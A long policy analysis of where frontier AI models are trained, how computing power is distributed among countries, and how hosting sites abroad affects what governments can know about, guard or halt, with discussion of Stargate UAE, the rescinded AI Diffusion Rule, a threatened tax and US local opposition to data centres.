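# Where frontier AI is trained, and which governments can see what it can do

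## Where frontier AI is trained, and what there is for a government to see

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Only a few companies carry out such runs, in data centres made up of buildings full of specialised chips, the largest of which can draw as much electricity as a city. Most of the largest sites are in the United States. Companies have begun to build big ones elsewhere, and governments disagree about whether they should, partly because hosting a data centre may give a country some knowledge of the work inside and some control over it. What happens in a training run and where the chips are now determine how much a government can know, and whether any one government could still see everything if the sites were in several countries.

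### What a training run is

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the trained weights can run the model. Training begins with more or less random weights. The chips take a batch of text, use the current weights to predict each next word or part of a word, measure how wrong the predictions were, and calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error. They make those changes and repeat the process with new batches many thousands of times. In a second stage, the developer trains the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, using worked examples and problems whose answers a program or another model can score.

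None of this arithmetic is difficult, but there is an enormous amount of it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, the one behind the model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. The usual unit of account for AI computing is Nvidia's H100 chip, which does at most about 2×10^15 operations a second by the specification in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The length of a run follows from a simple division:

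time = operations ÷ (number of chips × top speed of one chip × share of top speed actually reached)

A single H100 at full speed would take about 8,000 years to do the computation that went into Grok 4. A thousand of them running at a third of full speed would take 24 years, and 100,000 would take about three months. The one-third figure is an assumption, but real runs do fall well short of the chip's specified speed. Companies buy or rent more chips to finish sooner.

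Those chips also have to be linked, because a large model does not fit on one of them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill nearly four of the 140-gigabyte chips used to train it, and training needs several times more memory than that. So each chip holds a piece of the model, and the chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Many copies of the model also work on different parts of each batch, and with the usual methods all the copies must pool their proposed changes before the next step can begin. A slow connection anywhere leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, so developers usually pack them into one building or campus, with very fast cabling between them.

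A.X K1 also shows how much more computation frontier models take than ordinary ones. Its developers used between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days. Even if all 1,536 had run at full speed throughout, they would have done less than a twenty-fifth of the arithmetic used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models what makes countries attractive to data-centre builders. Its standard case is a 100-megawatt data centre, which it describes as large, "but no longer frontier-training scale".

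Developers also use their training chips for inference and research. Inference means running a finished model, to answer users or to do research. Each copy of the model needs only a modest group of chips, and the copies don't need to exchange anything, so a company can spread them over many sites close to its customers. Research computing consists of smaller experiments, such as trial runs, tests of new methods, and models that nobody will ever use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments. Final training runs therefore used less than half of OpenAI's chips that year, so a government cannot tell how much frontier training a developer does just by counting its chips.

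### Four levels of knowledge

What a government knows of frontier AI, its capability picture, has four levels:

1. The sites: where the data centres are, how big they are and how much power they draw.
2. The work: whose computations run there, and whether they are training, research or inference.
3. The capabilities: what the models can do, as test results show.
4. The unreleased models: which ones exist inside the companies that the public has not seen.

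Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how easily an observer can know about a site without knowing who uses it. In September 2024 it became the largest AI site in the world, with computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s. Anyone with satellite photographs can find the buildings and estimate their electrical power from the cooling equipment outside. The photographs don't show who uses the chips, and the site's ownership can be misleading. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns the site, but Epoch AI lists the user as Anthropic, a competitor.

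A government that learns of Anthropic's tenancy still cannot tell whether the company is training a model there or answering customers' questions. If the government finds out that a large training run is under way, the amount of computation gives it a rough idea of how strong the model will be. But learning whether the model can, for example, break into computer systems requires testing the model itself. Even a full set of test results for every model on sale would leave out a stronger one that the company has finished and kept for its own use.

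The argument from the second level upwards is inferred from how training works. Epoch AI's site data cover only owners, power, chips and sometimes users. A government can also reach a higher level without reaching the ones below it. For example, a regulator that receives test results from a developer may not know which site the model came from.

### Home state, host state and operator

Different governments and companies can have a claim to know something about a single site. The home state is the country where the developer is based, and the host state is the one where the data centre is located. The operator is the company that runs the data centre, and it may be neither the owner nor the developer.

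At Stargate UAE, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, these roles are divided among several companies and two states. OpenAI will use the site, so the home state is the United States, and the host state is the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 is paying for the project, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. G42 probably owns the chips too, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The Emirates have territorial jurisdiction, which is legal power over what happens on a state's own soil. The United States has nationality jurisdiction over OpenAI and Oracle, which is legal power over a state's own companies wherever they act.

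Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction for the whole AI industry, between where a firm has its headquarters and where production takes place. These can differ widely. Of the supply chain positions they recorded, Switzerland has nine through its companies and one through activity on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four through its territory. They warn that neither connection by itself establishes that a government is in control.

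It is unclear whether the Abu Dhabi site will ever host a frontier training run. According to Epoch AI's update of 18 November 2026, the site had no working chips, with the first 200 megawatts due in December and a full gigawatt in January 2028, though the newest detailed satellite image behind that forecast was a year old. The first phase should hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about five weeks on the assumptions used above. But the announced uses, as Converge Digest reported them, start with fast inference, which means running trained models rather than training new ones, followed by scientific discovery and innovation in industries such as energy.

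### Where the computing power stands

The best recent figures by country come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacture, so outsiders can track them from there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. It was 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news service's report on the same study (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls.

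Older figures are still in wide use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the US share at around 75% in 2025 and the EU share at less than 5%. For May 2025, Epoch AI gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The difference between that 15% and the later figure of 10% is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the earlier figure comes from a list of known clusters and the later one from trade and production data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study built on such a list, estimates that its list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, but judges the split between countries to be broadly representative.

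CNAS states that the United States and China together hold 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, based on Epoch AI's 2025 figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) also used Epoch AI's data, so similar shares in different reports may come from the same dataset.

All of these counts are least reliable for China. The Federal Reserve's staff treated their Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information comes out of the country. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025, and its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Trade records also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

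The American lead is clearer for single sites. The first five rows below are the largest AI data centres by power that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026. The sixth, taken from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, is a big Chinese site for comparison.

| Site | Place | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
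| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so sites next to each other in the table could easily be in the wrong order, but errors of that size are unlikely to account for the gap between Memphis and Inner Mongolia. Europe is further behind than China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

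Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that capacity is the power a site could draw, and that a site may run many jobs for several customers at once. If all of Colossus 2 worked on a single run at a third of its top speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about six days, though probably no one uses it that way for long.

Proposed sites are a little less American than existing ones. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America's share of the power in proposals for giant data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. These figures cover data centres of every kind, and developers don't build everything they propose.

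All of this concerns where chips are located, which is easy to confuse with who owns them and which country's developers use them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because, as Epoch AI points out, a company with its headquarters in one country may build in another. The writer Dror Poleg charts the computation behind frontier models by the countries associated with each model, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. By that method, a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would presumably still count as American.

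In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins took a census of the regions where the big cloud companies rent out AI chips. They classed countries with chips fit for training as "Compute North", those with chips better suited to inference as "Compute South", and those with none for rent as "Compute Desert". A host state would ask a similar question, but the census covers public clouds, and the sites in the table above mostly serve one developer or a few. The census is therefore a poor guide to where frontier runs happen.

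### How much frontier training happens abroad

American developers have probably done little or no frontier training outside the United States so far. The five largest known sites are all in the country, and Stargate UAE, OpenAI's first Stargate site abroad, had nothing running as of the November update. This is an inference from where the big sites are. Developers seldom publish where they trained a model, and their contracts with data-centre owners are often secret, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

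The inference could fail if a large foreign site had escaped notice. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range from 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. But Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than it does in the United States, and much of what it misses is likely to be data centres under 100 megawatts, which are hard to spot and too small for a frontier run. A hidden foreign site on the scale of Colossus therefore seems unlikely, though a mid-sized foreign site doing work that nobody has identified seems plausible.

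It is harder to tell where Chinese developers train their models. The policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can use AI chips remotely from another country, and that facilities in Malaysia are as reachable from Beijing as from Kuala Lumpur. Data centres full of American chips already serve Chinese models, according to Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Serving a model is inference, though, so this does not show how much training Chinese companies do outside China.

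Even the size of the training runs is partly guesswork. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and if computation has kept growing fivefold a year, developers have since carried out larger runs without publishing their size. When a company does publish a figure, outsiders may have trouble checking it. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* had to use technical papers, supply-chain data and press reports to assess whether this was plausible.

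## The case for keeping frontier training in the home country

American developers probably do nearly all their frontier training in the United States already, so the case for keeping it there is mostly about what they build next. Advocates want the home government to forbid, cap or tax large training sites abroad. They usually argue from security, jobs or the rivalry with China. They could also argue that a government can inspect, guard and shut down sites on its own soil. They seldom spell out this argument, though it bears most directly on what governments know.

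### What a foreign site puts at risk

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, lists the main dangers of building these sites abroad. It doesn't conclude that training should stay at home, but its list is a good starting point for that argument. The paper covers sites where companies develop frontier models, and it counts inference for research as part of development.

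One danger of training abroad is theft or sabotage. During training, a model's current weights sit in the site's memory and storage, so a thief could copy the partly trained model. The site also holds valuable software, training data and chips. Nvidia's H100s are small enough to smuggle out, though the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 would be harder to take. An intruder might also damage equipment, or keep hidden access to spy on or tamper with a model. Spies have targeted foreign telephone and data networks for decades, but Brookings thinks AI sites differ because so much value sits in one facility and a loss could so quickly become a strategic disadvantage.

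A foreign site presumably adds to the risk of theft, because the host government's intelligence service operates in its own country and American police and counter-intelligence officers can work there only by invitation. Thieves can also attack a site in Texas, and a corrupt employee can work anywhere, so the case for home siting depends heavily on how much more likely theft is abroad. Brookings has not yet estimated that difference.

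A host state can also use its laws to get what it wants without stealing anything. Its jurisdiction over its territory may let it order a company to hand over data or change how it runs the site. Brookings applies this concern even to close allies, whose legal and intelligence systems don't always serve American interests.

Data centres abroad are also exposed to physical attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a building's safety. Owners can reinforce the structure, put it underground or buy air defences, but these measures are expensive and may fail against a long series of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. This argument applies to dangerous regions and has little force against training in Finland or Canada.

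Brookings says that none of the risks it identifies "necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable". How serious they are depends on who operates the site, what work runs there and how closely the host's aims match Washington's. The paper opens a nine-month research project, and Brookings has yet to estimate how likely or severe the risks are. Google, which is itself building abroad, helps fund the project through its philanthropic arm, Google.org.

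### Leverage, and the comparison with Taiwan

The remaining risk is dependence. If American developers came to rely on data centres in another country, its government could use that reliance in a dispute, for instance by threatening to hold up power or permits unless the US government gave way on another issue. The developers couldn't just leave, because a large data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to replace.

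Brookings compares training frontier AI abroad with chipmaking. Companies saved a lot of money by letting advanced manufacturing concentrate in Taiwan, and the United States now depends on an island it may have to help defend. If training sites became similarly concentrated abroad, Washington might take on new commitments to protect them. Brookings calls the analogy useful but imperfect, and thinks AI sites are unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking.

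The comparison is even weaker for models that already exist. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which a developer could copy out over a ten-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. A host that shut down a site would stop the next model, but the developer could keep running its finished models elsewhere if it had copies and spare chips. The host therefore has leverage over future training, and that leverage grows with the share of the developer's chips it controls.

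That share is small at present. The first phase of Stargate UAE should have about a twentieth of the combined computing power of the five largest American sites. Dependence is therefore a poor reason to forbid the first foreign site, though it is a reason to watch the total computing power abroad and to avoid putting too much of it in one country.

Building at home doesn't end dependence on other countries. The chips would still come by way of Taiwan. Large data centres also need large power transformers, and imports met 71% of American demand for these in 2023, according to official figures cited in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute. But a foreign supplier can delay an expansion, while a host state can shut down a site that is already running.

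### The one detailed attempt at a cap

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States issued a rule that would have limited how much AI computing power companies could place in most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule and justified it on grounds of national security and foreign policy.

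The US AI diffusion rule sorted countries by how far the US government trusted them. It exempted 18 allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, capped chip exports to about 120 other countries, and kept chips from adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), each capped country had an absolute limit on chips, and companies from the most trusted countries that met high security standards could apply for a special status that let them deploy up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in a capped country.

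The 7% limit would have allowed some very large training runs in capped countries, while keeping most of each company's computing power out of any one of them. A company with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s worldwide could have placed 105,000 in one capped country, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three months. To put a site as large as Stargate UAE's first phase there, a company would have needed the equivalent of 3.6 million worldwide.

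Small orders were exempt from the caps. Under a licence exception, the rule (BIS, 2025) let a single buyer receive chips with up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year. This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the allowance was about 1,700 H100s a year. That many chips could train a model like A.X K1, but would take about 14 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

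BIS also restricted who could use the chips. The exception for allied countries applied only if the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in one of them too. Buyers had to promise not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The rule also controlled the weights of such models, which a cap on chips alone would not have covered because a company can send weights abroad without shipping hardware. Under the allied exception, a company could store these weights abroad only in facilities that met set security guidelines.

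None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement. The same month, Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

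The diplomatic objection is serious. Any cap that varies by country has to rank governments, and the low-ranked ones may offer their money and electricity to someone else. A uniform cap avoids the ranking but burdens close allies for no clear gain in security.

The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the motives behind the rule would outlast the Biden administration. It was right, though the rule itself was gone within four months.

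### Trump's threat of a tax

On 20 November 2026, eighteen months after dropping the caps, Trump told a White House press conference that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he first said the government would not allow companies to do this, then that they could but would have to pay.

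Trump's reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He didn't explain how. He may have meant that China would end up controlling the sites, or that it would win the industry away from the United States. The second reading fits better with his complaint at the same event that letting chipmaking move abroad had been "very destructive to our country" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). He also cited jobs (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). The strongest version of his case adds lost industry to the military risk in the Taiwan argument, because a country that lets the work go wherever it is cheapest may not get it back.

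Trump's only example was a project in Finland, which does little to support the argument about China. He didn't name the company, but Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data-centre sites. Finland is a NATO ally, and Trump didn't explain how China would take a data centre there. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reported that he had already objected to Google's plan in September, when he said the company was building there because it found American permits too hard to get. If he was right about Google's motive, quicker permits would address the cause, while a tax would only make building abroad more expensive.

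Trump gave no rate, starting date or list of companies, and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. Bragg (2026) pointed out in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that it is unclear how he would proceed, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The White House published no policy that day, and there seems to have been no public step towards the tax by early December 2026. The threat may still affect decisions. Three days after the press conference, the Middle Eastern business magazine MEED ran the headline *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). It valued the region's data-centre plans at $153 billion.

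He also did not distinguish between training and inference. Companies often need foreign sites to answer users quickly, to keep services running when one site fails, or to obey laws that require local processing of data. A tax on every foreign data centre would also apply to those uses. Someone worried about frontier training would have reason to tax or license only the sites big enough for it, or to attach conditions to what runs there.

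Even a well-designed tax would work only if the United States could host the data centres it kept in the country. Grid connections take years in some parts of the country, and many communities now fight new data centres. If those limits hold, some of the computing power the tax was meant to bring home would never be built. Trump said companies should pay communities to accept data centres and build their own power plants. Developers are building their own plants faster in the United States than in most other large economies, according to Brookings, though gas turbines are in short supply. The day before, the Senate had also passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the bill still needed the House's approval.

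### Inspecting, guarding and halting

Another argument for home siting is that a government has more power over data centres within its borders. It can pass a law that lets inspectors in, post guards and screen the staff. If a training run looks dangerous, it can order the operator to stop or have the electricity cut off. Abroad it needs the host government's consent for most of this, and the host may refuse or take weeks to decide. If frontier models could become dangerous enough for a government to need these powers at short notice, it should want the training done at home.

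This argument is a reconstruction. Trump cited China and jobs, and the Diffusion Rule was based on national security and foreign policy. Brookings comes closest to making the argument when it warns that American authorities may be unable to control the dangers to sites in unstable regions, but that warning is about guarding a site, not learning what its models can do.

The case for keeping training in the home country is strongest when the government needs to guard or halt it. The US government could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop work at Stargate UAE, but it could not send police to make sure the chips were idle, or easily prevent G42, their probable owner, from using them for something else. It could do both at a site in Texas if a suitable law were in place.

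The location of training matters less for what a government knows. Hosting a site helps a government with the lowest level of the capability picture, and a right of inspection could help with the second. But the government must mostly learn from the developer what a model can do and which models the company has kept unreleased, and the home state can demand that information wherever the training took place. A government that never passes an inspection law, or never hires people who can tell a training run from inference, may also know little more about a site at home than about one abroad.

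Export controls can also give a government some knowledge of computing clusters abroad. Under the Diffusion Rule, a seller would have had to send BIS a signed certificate from any allied buyer whose chips under the exception added up to about 16,000 H100s. The US government would have learned who owned the large clusters in those countries without hosting them, though it could not have learned from the certificate alone what the owners were training.

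Keeping American training at home also wouldn't give Washington a view of Chinese training. If every government kept its own developers' training within its borders, the United States and China would each host their own frontier runs without gaining a view of the other's, and most other countries would host none.

For American companies, training at home would do the most to give one government a complete view of what their models can do. The US government would have legal power over both the companies and the data centres. It would also be the only government able to halt the training or take it over. People who trust it to use those powers well will see this as a reason to keep training at home. Other countries, and Americans who fear that a future administration might seize the most capable models for its own ends, have reason to want some of the sites outside US control.

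## The firms' case for building where power and capital come soonest

A company that has ordered a hundred thousand chips needs a site with enough electricity to run them. Most American developers still build in the United States. They consider building abroad when they could get electricity sooner there, or when a host government offers to pay for much of the project. Chinese developers go abroad because American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

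### Why training can go almost anywhere

A model can be trained far from its users because training does not keep anyone waiting for a reply, as a chatbot query does. The chips need little from outside the site except the training data, and the developer can copy out the weights when the run ends. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to go from New York to Abu Dhabi and back, which makes no difference to a training run that lasts three months.

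Distance isn't yet a serious problem for most inference either, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, though they expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Laws restrict the location of inference more than distance does, because many countries require companies to process some data within their borders. Copyright law may make training difficult in some places, but otherwise a developer can choose a training site almost entirely for its power supply. So training is easier than inference to move abroad if companies want to escape delays at home.

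### What a year's delay costs

A data centre's time to power is the time from its approval to its first running chips. In a June 2026 Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that time to power matters more than electricity prices or taxes to a company choosing a country to build in. They modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia's GB200 chips and calculated what it would be worth in each of ten countries. The model adds up twelve years of income, subtracts the cost of chips, construction, power, staff and taxes, and adds an estimate of the business's value at the end of that period. It discounts future income by about 6% a year.

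In the United States the site comes out at roughly $10 billion. The authors then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| No state tax breaks | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |

Most of the modeled cost of a year's delay, rounded to $550 million, comes from the discount rate. If every payment into and out of the project comes a year later, its value today is divided by 1.06. That is a loss of 5.7%, or about $570 million on $10 billion. The model assumes that the company still gets its twelve years of income after the delay. A company with more expensive capital would lose a larger share. At 10% a year, the loss would be 9%.

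For frontier training, even that estimate is probably too low. Frontier runs grow so quickly that a frontier-sized site finished a year late may be too small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss the advantage of getting a stronger model first, but they value the chips at their rental price, about $10 an hour each, which doesn't seem to include that advantage.

Electricity prices matter relatively little because the equipment costs so much. Chips and other computing hardware make up about 80% of the upfront cost of a current AI data centre, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in the paper. This hardware costs about the same everywhere. Electricity generally takes less than a tenth of an American site's revenue. The paper concludes from these figures that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American power price to open a year sooner.

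The consultancy CRA (2025) got a much smaller number, calculating that a large cloud company would pay almost 25% more for energy to gain a year. Much of the difference probably comes from the chips. CRA assumed a capital cost of about $12 million per megawatt, which leaves little for chips, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts a building with power but no chips at $9–11 million per megawatt. Waiting a year costs more when the idle equipment is more valuable, so the Carnegie figure is likely to be closer for a site full of new AI chips. Both calculations still favour paying extra for speed.

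### Which countries are fastest

The United Arab Emirates is fastest, at about 22 months from approval to operation. The United States takes 24 months, the United Kingdom 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority. An American project may have to deal with several utilities, grid operators, regulators and landowners. In 2023, a new power source took five years on average to connect to the American grid.

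American developers get around much of this by installing gas turbines on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 18 months if it does so and 30 months if it waits for the grid, an average of 24. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

Small changes in these timelines reorder the countries:

| Scenario | Result among the ten countries |
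|---|---|
| Default | UAE first, United States second |
| US projects nine months faster | United States first |
| US projects a year slower | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| Short Gulf war (six-month delay, dearer construction and insurance) | UAE site worth 1.7% less than a US one |
| Long Gulf war (one-year delay, costs higher still) | UAE sixth, its site worth 7.8% less than a US one |

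The reordering looks dramatic partly because the sites are so close in value. In the default case, the Emirati site is worth only 3.5% more than the American one. A 5% increase in income would add 8.5% to a site's value, so a small difference in what customers pay could outweigh that advantage. The estimates use the same income for every country. This assumption is questionable for inference, since cloud companies charge different prices in different places, but it suits training well, because a developer can sell access to the finished model anywhere.

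The Emirati lead also rests on very little evidence. The 22-month estimate comes largely from Epoch AI's forecast for one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. The paper reports moderate-to-high confidence in its American timeline and moderate-to-low confidence in all the others. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States therefore means little, but the gap of a year and a half between the United States and Germany is probably real.

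Their default timelines also leave out the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In September, six people told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the planned 5-gigawatt campus of which Stargate UAE is the first part (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The government now seems likely to build a network of sites around the country, some underground, instead of one large campus. Work on the first phase was continuing with some changes. If its first 200 megawatts start up in December as forecast, the war will have delayed that phase only slightly. The later phases are much harder to predict, and Reuters could not determine how the new plan would affect their cost or schedule.

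A 100-megawatt site is too small for frontier training. The largest site in March 2026 was ten times as big, at about a gigawatt. The paper argues that the finances are similar at that size because most costs rise in line with the number of chips. This seems right, but the time needed to get power seems less comparable. On-site turbines work well for a few hundred megawatts, while the paper predicts that most gigawatt sites will eventually need the grid.

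The site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, passed a gigawatt on grid power in March 2026, according to Cleanview. Together with Carnegie's account of the site's first 18 months, that implies it took a little over two years to reach that size. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Stargate UAE should need about two and a half years for a somewhat larger first phase. At the scale that matters for frontier training, building in the Emirates may therefore be no faster than building at a good American site.

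### The backlash in the United States

The scenario in which American projects slip by a year became more plausible during 2026. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed.

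State and local governments had already begun to restrict data centre construction. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, a temporary ban on building data centres above 20 megawatts. The governor vetoed it in April, but 14 states had considered one by June, according to the Rockefeller Institute. New York adopted a moratorium, and Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* counts at least 20 Ohio municipalities with moratoriums and describes Hill County's one-year ban as the first in Texas.

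The midterm elections of 3 November made the problem worse for developers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters backed some form of restriction or ban in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). Those states contain three of the world's five largest AI sites: Stargate Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta.

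It is too early to say how much building this will stop. In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) found that 12 of the 34 governors whose elections had been decided supported bans or moratoriums, but it warns that keeping campaign promises still depends on legislatures, regulators and the limits of a governor's powers. None of the three new governors had taken office by early December. In *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says, more mildly, that they promised to re-examine the expansion.

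A bipartisan bill in Congress would stop new data centres of 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the grid. That would cover every new frontier training site, except presumably those that generate all their own power. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres altogether. Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought in June that this second bill was unlikely to take effect, and even in the new Congress it would have to get past a president who wants data centres built in the United States.

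A local ban doesn't necessarily send a project abroad, because a developer blocked in Hill County can try the next county, and one blocked in New York can try Texas. American developers have built quickly so far because they could pick the friendliest state. Foreign sites become attractive when the friendly states start to run out. A pause in Texas would therefore matter far more than one in New York, since the Texas grid connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country.

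Carnegie's estimates of time to power would miss much of the delay caused by a moratorium, because they start only when a project has its main permits and a plan for its electricity. If a moratorium held up a 100-megawatt project for a year, the model's estimate of the cost would be roughly $550 million, more than the loss of all state tax breaks.

The effect on foreign building is still mostly a prediction. AGSI reports that American companies are exploring ways to move some computing abroad, and *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests they may look to Latin America. Neither claim is specifically about frontier training.

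### What the Gulf offers

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates want to attract this displaced demand and can offer money as well as electricity. Reuters reports that Stargate UAE alone, which G42 is paying for, will cost $30 billion. The state-backed Saudi company Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

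Carnegie's model assumes that a large technology company pays for the site out of its own cash, so it can't show how much this money matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that subsidies have to be very large to change a project's economics, which is probably true for Google or Amazon. But OpenAI and Anthropic often rent computing power that other companies have paid for, so for them $30 billion from a host may determine whether a site is built at all.

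Gulf capital can also pay for American training capacity, though. In return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. An American developer may therefore be able to raise money from a rich foreign investor without moving its chips to the investor's country.

The region's electricity supply is also limited. The Gulf countries produced a little over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of American production. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's planned sites would use about 12% of that if they ran constantly at full capacity. The region can probably support several frontier training sites, but it would struggle to take over the whole American expansion, and some analysts doubt that its grids are reliable enough. Partly for this reason, Phillips-Robins and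 colleagues want democracies to share the building among themselves instead.

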